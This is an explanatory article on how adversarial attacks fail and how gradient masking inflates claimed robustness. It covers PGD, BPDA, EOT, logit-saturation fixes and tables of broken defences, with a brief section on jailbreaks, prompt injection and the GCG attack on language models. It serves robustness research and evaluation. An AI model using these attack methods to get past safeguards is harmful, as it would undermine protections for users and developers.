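# Gradient masking, detector artifacts and the checks for failed adversarial attacks

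## Adversarial attacks and what a failed one shows

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the model themselves and counting how often the attack fails. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack was weak or faulty, and the count doesn't distinguish between these causes. This problem first became clear with image classifiers in the 2010s and has returned with the safeguards of large language models. The problem is common. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that hundreds of defences had been proposed, but the claims of only a handful had held up.

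### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel, passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. It picks the digit with the highest probability. The adjustable numbers in the layers are called parameters, written θ, and training sets them using a loss L(θ, x, y). The higher the probability the model gives to the true label y of an input x, the smaller the loss. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

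An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, explicitly distinguishes this gradient from the gradient with respect to the parameters. In writing on attacks, "the model's gradients" usually means the gradient with respect to the input.

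An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a model get it wrong. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look identical to a person, one of which the paper's network labels as a yield sign. Without limits, the attacker could simply submit a picture of a yield sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the limits as a distance. The changed input may lie at most ε from the original, where ε, the perturbation bound, is small enough that the true label should not change. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. A common setting is ε = 8/255, which means that no value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Carlini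 and colleagues concede that real attackers don't follow this rule, but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow rule will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for adversarial examples within the bound is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for images. It repeats one update:

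$$\delta_{t+1} = P_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\; x+\delta_t,\; y)\big)$$

Here δₜ is the perturbation after t steps, that is, the list of changes to the pixel values of the original image x. It starts at zero or at a random point within the bound. The gradient ∇ₓL tells in which direction to move each value so that the loss on the true label y goes up. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection P_ε then returns any change that has gone past the bound to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth would take it to 10/255, and the projection puts it back at 8/255. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" is in the name because one can equally describe it as descending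 the negative of the loss.)

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of full size ε. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss. It can still stop at a local peak, so attackers restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of a few test images and found that the final losses were very close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks don't reach.

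PGD usually fools an undefended model quickly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps per image against an ordinary network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, at ε = 4/255. But some images take thousands of steps, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

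The true robust accuracy of a classifier, for a given ε, is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testers cannot check every perturbation, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 most of these can take 17 levels, which makes on the order of 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidate images around each original. Instead, they run an attack that tries a few dozen or a few thousand candidates per image, and report the share of test images for which it found no error. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound, as Doldo and colleagues note.

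Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then fools it on 300 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 33%, because its denominator is the 900 images the model originally got right, following the convention described in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026). The 300 failures are certain because each has a concrete image, within the bound, that anyone can feed to the model. The attack found no adversarial examples for the other 600, but they may still exist, so the true robust accuracy could be 60% or 5%.

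Testing a model with an attack can only overestimate its robustness, and using more test images does not reduce that error, unlike the error in an ordinary test score, which can go in either direction and shrinks as the test set grows. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the size of this error obscurity. They defined it as the average loss if every input received its worst permitted perturbation, minus the average loss under the attack actually used. Their stronger attack was gradient-free, meaning that it tried inputs and compared outputs without using the model's gradients. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence on small colour photographs, from 75% to under 10%, and that of a denoising defence on ImageNet from 75% to zero. A model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples started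 lower, at 47%, but had no comparable drop.

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor. Gomes illustrates the difference by drawing the input as a point near a boundary, beyond which the model gives the wrong label. In a weak model, the boundary is close and the gradient points towards it. In a robust model, the boundary is farther away. In a third drawing, the boundary is still close, but the gradient no longer points towards it. An attack that follows the gradient fails in both the second and third cases.

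Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one working method is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while its designer must show that no attack works. What a successful attack refutes depends on what was claimed. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the model fails on 40% of images, so, as Jung and Szyller point out, one more adversarial example does not contradict it. An attack that lowers the accuracy well below 60% does. Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within ε changes the label of a particular input, and a single counterexample refutes it.

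### Two budgets and two kinds of access

The literature uses "budget" for two different things. Carlini and colleagues use "perturbation budget" for the perturbation bound ε, and Jung and Szyller still do. Doldo and colleagues use "iteration budget" for the maximum number of steps PGD may take. This is a search budget, a limit on the effort an attack may use, whether in steps, restarts, queries, samples, computation or money. Raising ε can lower the model's true robust accuracy because the model must withstand larger changes, whereas raising the search budget leaves the true accuracy unchanged. If the tester keeps every success already found, a larger search can only lower the measured accuracy towards the true value or leave it the same.

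Attacks also differ in how much access they require to the model. A white-box attack has full access, including to the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes attackers who receive the model's scores for every possible answer from those who receive only the final answer. Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs leak. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge to target the particular defence under test. White-box access includes everything a black-box attacker has, so robustness to every white-box attack implies robustness to every black-box attack, but not the reverse.

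### Language models

Developers train large language models, or add filters around them, so that they decline certain requests. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, to try to make the model act against the user's wishes.

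The perturbation bound used for images does not apply to language models. It keeps an image's true label fixed, because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A harmful answer, however, is a failure whatever the input was, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that researchers therefore nearly always let the attacker write anything. Researchers may still set a limit by convention to compare attacks. *Claudini* (2026), which compares attacks that append a string of text to a request, holds the length of that string and the amount of computation constant, treating the input limit and the search budget separately.

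Success is also harder to establish, because someone or something has to decide whether a text counts as harmful, whereas a wrong label is plain to see. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this judge as a function that takes the request and the response and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate is the share of ones. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. Each is a proxy for the criterion the tester cares about, and each can be wrong.

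That undermines the asymmetry between success and failure. A successful attack on an image classifier can be verified directly, but an apparent success on a language model may be the judge's mistake. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found their accuracy often close to chance. The sample was difficult, since people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, but those are the responses that make up a reported success rate. Success rates were most distorted for attacks that draw many samples and count as successful if any one is flagged. One such attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag about ten of them. Judges also miss real successes, so an attack that appears to fail may have succeeded.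 *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore reports both the false positive rate, because it directly inflates the attack success rate, and recall, the share of real successes that the judge catches.

The search itself is also harder in text. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attacker must replace one token with a different one. The gradient may not predict the effect of so large a change. The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), looks for a string of tokens that makes a chosen reply more likely. As *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes, it uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the one with the best actual loss. According to Nasr and colleagues, this takes 500 steps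 of 512 queries each for a string of just 20 tokens. The gradient may add little even to the shortlist. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested a version of GCG that picked replacements at random, and on a Qwen model it did about as well as the standard version, and sometimes better. That result covers one model and one kind of task, but it agrees with Nasr and colleagues, who re-evaluated twelve language-model defences and still call gradient attacks on text unreliable.

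Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a failed attack can be misleading. Two attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, rarely made Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic language, produce any; the best success rate was 8%. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers tested the attacks on a smaller model, GPT-2, using tasks that brute force had already solved. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. The low score on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness. The researchers also attacked chatbots that accept images as well as text, and running PGD on the pixels succeeded every time.

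### Where the term "gradient masking" came from

In text, the form of the input makes the gradient a poor guide. On images the gradient normally works well, but a model or a defence can spoil it, which Papernot and colleagues called gradient masking. They had built a black-box attack on classifiers that companies hosted online, using only the labels the classifiers returned. They sent inputs to the target, trained their own surrogate model on its answers, used ordinary gradient methods to make adversarial examples for the surrogate, and tried those examples on the target. An adversarial example transfers when it is prepared on one model and also succeeds on another, and 84% of theirs transferred to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind.

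They then applied the method to defences, arguing that many merely produce a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the most similar stored example, is a simple case. It has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can use a surrogate's gradients to search for them.

Defensive distillation was an early example of gradient masking. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, softened by a parameter called the temperature. At the time, it was one of the two defences with the best experimental record. Papernot and colleagues trained distilled digit classifiers at three temperatures. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network with full access, but succeeded at every temperature when they prepared the attack on an undistilled surrogate. Robustness cannot explain this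 pattern, because the attacker with less access did better. Papernot and colleagues explained it by arguing that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training data.

Adversarial training, which feeds a model adversarial examples as it learns, had mixed results in the same experiments. Against a network trained on perturbations of 0.15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a direct attack with perturbations of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of inputs and an attack through a surrogate succeeded on 39%. After training at 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%, so the surrogate revealed little that the direct attack had missed. Gradient masking can therefore arise during training without any identifiable component causing it. Athalye and colleagues later introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from a defence's design.

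## When the model's gradients do not guide the attack

PGD needs a gradient that points at least roughly towards inputs the model gets wrong. Obfuscated gradients may fail to do this, and Athalye and colleagues sort them into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the model contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical trouble, such as outputs so confident that the gradient rounds to zero. Stochastic gradients come from models that behave randomly at test time, so the gradient changes with each random draw. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep or looped computation, which makes the gradient shrink or blow up on the way back to the input.

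To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks, and none came with a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Several of the examples below are from that study.

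### Saturated outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit zᵢ. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient with respect to the input as

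$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every term in the gradient has a weight that approaches zero as the model grows confident. With only two classes, the true class y and another class o, the exact gradient is p_o(∇z_o − ∇z_y). Higher confidence makes this gradient smaller but doesn't change its direction, and PGD uses only the sign of each entry. Saturation would therefore not harm the attack in exact arithmetic, but it can in the computer's limited-precision number format.

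If the true logit exceeds the other by 20, the other class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ below it, so the true-class probability rounds to exactly 1 and the weight p_y − 1 becomes zero. The weight p_o stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near zero than near one. PGD still changes the input, but only to raise z_o, without accounting for z_y.

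At a gap of 110, p_o is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number the format can hold is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so p_o becomes zero too. With both weights zero, the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD returns the same image at every step.

One repair is to climb the difference between logits instead:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

In the two-class case, the gradient of the loss z_o − z_y is ∇z_o − ∇z_y, whether the gap between the logits is 2 or 110. Another fix is to shrink the logits before the softmax. In the example, dividing them by 110 reduces the gap to 1 and raises p_o to 0.27, and the model's decision stays the same because division preserves the order of the logits. Croce and Hein tried this on a published model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Before rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and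 PGD was useless. Rescaling alone gave a much lower robust accuracy.

They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 multiplies numerator and denominator alike, so it cancels.

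Much of the apparent strength of defensive distillation, an early case of gradient masking, came from saturation. The method divides the logits by a temperature T during training but not at test time, so the network learns logits about T times larger than it otherwise would, and these saturate the softmax. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the method, reported as a success that gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got 96.4% of digit images classified as a chosen wrong digit. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary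 network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Attacks using a loss on the logits succeeded every time. However, FGSM still failed after the researchers divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why, so saturation may not fully account for the defence's apparent strength.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses against 30 published models. For nearly all of the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, switching from cross-entropy to the logit difference changed the measured robust accuracy by less than three points, and on a few the accuracy rose slightly. On one model, trained by a method called neural level sets, it fell from 79.12% to 40.07%. Saturation therefore rarely matters among these models, but its effect can be large. Yu and colleagues' own loss keeps the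 cross-entropy but divides the logits by their current gap and multiplies them by a factor recomputed at each step to minimise rounding error. It gave a lower measured robust accuracy than plain cross-entropy on all 30 models.

### Zero gradients without any defence

Saturation can occur even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in an oval on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty ovals, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On a ResNet-20, a common image network, trained only on clear cases, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. On a small convolutional network, it was zero for all the filled ovals and none of the empty ones. A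 support vector machine, a much simpler linear model, never produced a zero gradient on these images.

Tracing the computation by hand for two similar-looking marks showed how the gradient failed. The first mark had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of about 98, and its second probability came out as zero. The correct value was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, where 32-bit numbers start to lose precision and fast hardware often rounds to zero. The second mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which left a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a working gradient. A shorter number format that graphics processors use for speed can make zeros more common. Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can be zero there too.

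The DLR loss needs a third class, and a ballot oval has only two. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept just the numerator, which is the logit difference again. They ran both losses with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Model and training data | Perturbation bound | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, including ambiguous marks | 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
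| VGG-16, including ambiguous marks | 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear cases only | 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-20, clear cases only | 255/255 | 100% | 0% |
| Support vector machine, including ambiguous marks | 16/255 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A bound of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the entire image, so if accuracy is still 100%, the attack must be broken. But the same ResNet-20 lost almost no accuracy at 16/255 after the attack's loss was repaired, so it withstood small changes fairly well even though its gradients had been useless to the attack. A zero gradient shows that a test is uninformative, and the model may or may not be robust.

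In one scenario the researchers worked out, a race with a two-point margin flips if the attack succeeds on 10% of the ballots that leave that race blank. Even a robust accuracy of 90%, which is excellent by the field's standards, would not protect that election.

### Steps without a useful derivative

Some defences process the image with an operation whose derivative does not exist or is zero almost everywhere. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds, and 0.69 gives the same code. The derivative is zero between thresholds and undefined at them, so backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of the gradient, cannot pass a useful gradient back through the encoding.

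Athalye and colleagues get past such a step with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence when it computes the model's output, but substitutes a smooth function when it computes the gradient. In the simplest case the defence is a preprocessor g that returns something close to its input, such as a denoiser or JPEG compression. Its derivative is then roughly that of the identity function, which is 1, and

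$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses it to update the original. More generally, to get a gradient through a non-differentiable layer fⁱ, the attacker can use any differentiable function close to it. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), where k/l is the threshold. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but it is still usable over many steps.

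The smooth function should replace the original only in the backward pass. When it was used in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend. An attacker who uses it in both passes is optimising against a different model, and the result may not carry over to the real one.

The thermometer encoding paper tested its defense with a custom attack, which left 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at the same bound and to 1% at half that bound. The paper also reported 80% accuracy after adversarial training with its own attack. Because that attack was getting stuck, the training didn't prepare the model for a stronger one. BPDA reduced the trained model's accuracy to 30%, well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

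With BPDA, the attacker chooses the approximation, and a poor choice produces another misleading failure. For example, developers train spiking neural networks, whose units either fire a pulse or don't, using a smooth substitute for the true derivative, and many testers reused that substitute for the attack. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) tried seven substitutes and found that the choice greatly affected attack success and that the worst one varied between experiments. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore runs the attack with several substitutes and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also uses more than one attack on its own partly discrete classifier, which it acknowledges obfuscates gradients. It prepares adversarial examples on a smooth version of the model, adds a gradient-free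 attack on the real one, and reports the lowest accuracy across these attacks.

### Randomness at test time

A defence may resize the image by a random amount, add noise or switch off random units before each prediction. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, but the defence uses a new draw for the next prediction. A step along that gradient may therefore have no effect on the new prediction, even if it would have helped with the original draw.

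What the attacker needs is a perturbation that works on average. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) therefore maximises the expected loss over the defence's random transformations t, drawn from a distribution T. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L(f(t(x)),y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

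Each step of the attack now costs k gradients instead of one.

One ICLR defence rescaled each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it at random to 331 by 331 pixels. Its designers optimised an attack against a small, fixed set of these resizing and padding patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They wrote that using a larger set would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. The earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. The researchers first had to fix a numerical fault in that defence, whose backward pass divided by numbers close to zero.

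Randomness alone may not stop even plain PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested a defence that picks one network at random from a group of ordinary networks. When the networks shared an architecture and had only standard training, PGD without EOT found perturbations that fooled all of them. It failed against a more diverse group. EOT's averaging matters when different random draws need different perturbations.

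A recent defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", combined randomness with a second obstacle. It classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, collects predictions from different layers, and merges them with an operation called CrossMax, which subtracts the highest scores, sorts what remains and returns, for each class, the third-highest. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random draw. They then took the attack apart on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255:

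| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax, tried on the real defence | 32.6% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same with more steps, up to 100 draws per step and a loss on the logits | 11.3% |

Removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy caused the largest single drop. Attacks optimised against this altered model transferred to the full defence, unlike in the PixelDefend case. Zhang and colleagues found that using too few draws made the attack much weaker, while using more than 100 brought no consistent gain. Ten draws had been enough for activation pruning, so no fixed number is safe for every defence.

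### Very deep or looped computation

Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰; if each scales it by 1.5, the product is about 4 × 10¹⁷. A defence that repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as its next input behaves like one very deep network, so its gradients can vanish or explode.

PixelDefend uses a generative model, trained to judge which images are likely, to nudge an input pixel by pixel towards something more typical before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack through the whole process impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and they claimed 46% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Because the cleaned image resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to treat the cleaning step as the identity function when computing gradients, which reduced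 the accuracy to 9%.

They also proposed a change of variables, for defences that move each input onto a restricted set of images. Let g be the loop that does this. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves alone, writes x = h(z), and searches over z:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

The loop has dropped out of the calculation. Defense-GAN invites this approach. It has a generator G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image of a digit, and it classifies an input x by first searching for the generated image closest to x. The attacker can therefore look for an adversarial example among the generator's own images by minimising

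$$\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where the first part keeps the image close to the original, ℓ is small when the classifier gets the image wrong, and c sets the balance. This succeeded on every image, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as those needed against an unprotected classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged. The search Defense-GAN really performs is imperfect and moves the image elsewhere, which happens to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time. This is the defence they broke only partly, and what protected it was an inaccuracy, with its basic principle already refuted.

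Current defences of this kind use diffusion models, which add noise to the input and remove it over many steps. Testers usually lacked the memory to store every intermediate result for backpropagation, so they approximated the gradient. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Others used BPDA. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) backpropagated directly through the defence, or through a version with fewer denoising steps if memory ran out. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, which cleans images without diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

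So the identity approximation that broke PixelDefend is a poor substitute for the purifier's gradient here. It assumes that every perturbation passes through the purifier intact. The attacker needs to find the perturbations that actually do, and only a gradient through the purifier contains that information. Lee and Kim recommend using the full gradient when there is enough memory to compute it.

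*ADBM* (2024) points out that their shortened process still misses the full gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by backpropagating through one segment of the diffusion process at a time. The more common solution is gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It takes longer but gives the exact gradient, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines it with EOT. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages of the kind AI agents read, does the same and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression, the one step that has no derivative. Even an exact method needs correct code, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work that found purification pipelines returning wrong gradients.

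### What was left of the nine defences

The full results of the ICLR study follow. Bounds are on a scale from 0 to 1. Most use the ℓ∞ norm; the two marked ℓ₂ limit the root-mean-square change over the whole image.

| Defence | Obfuscated gradients | Data | Bound | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
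| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 0.005 (ℓ₂) | 55% |
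| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the datasets and perturbation bounds differ. Defense-GAN's 55% was measured on digits, which are far easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images. Some designers had also proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives results only for the method alone. For PixelDefend, the combination was no more robust than adversarial training by itself.

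Adversarial training survived, in the sense that Athalye and colleagues could not get below the accuracy its designers had claimed. It adds nothing to the model that could break a gradient. It changes only the parameters, by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

At every step of adversarial training, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the worst perturbation it can find, and the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on it. The published figure came from the same sort of strong iterative attack, so it was modest from the start, and the designers had already checked for the usual symptoms of gradient masking. Cascade adversarial training is a similar case. Its designers claimed 16% accuracy under attack, and the new attacks reduced it to 15%.

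Adversarial training protects a model only as well as the attack used during training, as thermometer encoding showed. A model trained against single-step attacks can learn to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues add that adversarial training was hard to do on ImageNet and that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against other kinds of perturbation.

### Imbalanced gradients

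A model can be deterministic, differentiable and free of rounding trouble and still send PGD the wrong way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a cause in the loss itself. The logit difference has two parts, and so does its gradient:

$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

where z_max is the largest logit among the wrong classes. An attack can succeed by raising z_max, by lowering z_y, or both. If the two parts point in opposite directions, the larger one decides.

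Suppose an input has a single value, x = 0, which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and +2. The first part of the gradient is −1 and the second is +3. The sum is +2, so PGD moves right and ends at +2. If the loss flattens out on that side, the model is still correct there, and PGD misses an adversarial example at −2. It would have found that example by following only the first part of the gradient.

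The proposed remedy, margin decomposition, starts by climbing one part at a time, alternating between them from one restart to the next. After a set number of steps K′ it returns to the full loss:

$$L_k^r = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & k < K',\ r \text{ even} \\ -z_y & k < K',\ r \text{ odd} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & k \ge K' \end{cases}$$

Here k is the number of steps and r is the number of restarts. Ma and colleagues applied it to 17 defences based on adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For six of them, it lowered the measured accuracy to more than two percentage points below the best result from four other untargeted attacks. The drops could be far larger compared with PGD alone. Measured accuracy fell from 73.05% to 45.07% for adversarial interpolation training, but only from 45.32% to 44.70% for standard adversarial training.

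Label smoothing was one suspected cause. It trains the model to give the true class slightly less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes. This flattens the wrong-class logits, so ∇z_max becomes small and the other part of the gradient dominates. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. Adding label smoothing raised it to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still brought it to 0%. With adversarial training, smoothing appeared to raise the accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%, but margin decomposition gave 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the whole apparent gain was a measurement error.

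They also devised a ratio that compares how strongly each part dominates across the input's pixels. A high ratio is a reason for suspicion but doesn't measure robustness. MART, one of the 17, had a higher ratio than Sense, another of them, but was about 11 points more robust under their attack.

Testers may not need the new attack to avoid this error. Targeting each wrong class in turn with the DLR loss reduced the accuracy of adversarial interpolation training to 37.53%, compared with 37.54% for margin decomposition used in the same way. AutoAttack, which includes such a targeted attack, came within half a percentage point of Ma and colleagues' own package on every model. Imbalanced gradients are mainly a problem for evaluations that use only one loss and no target class.

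## Faults in attack code, settings and input handling

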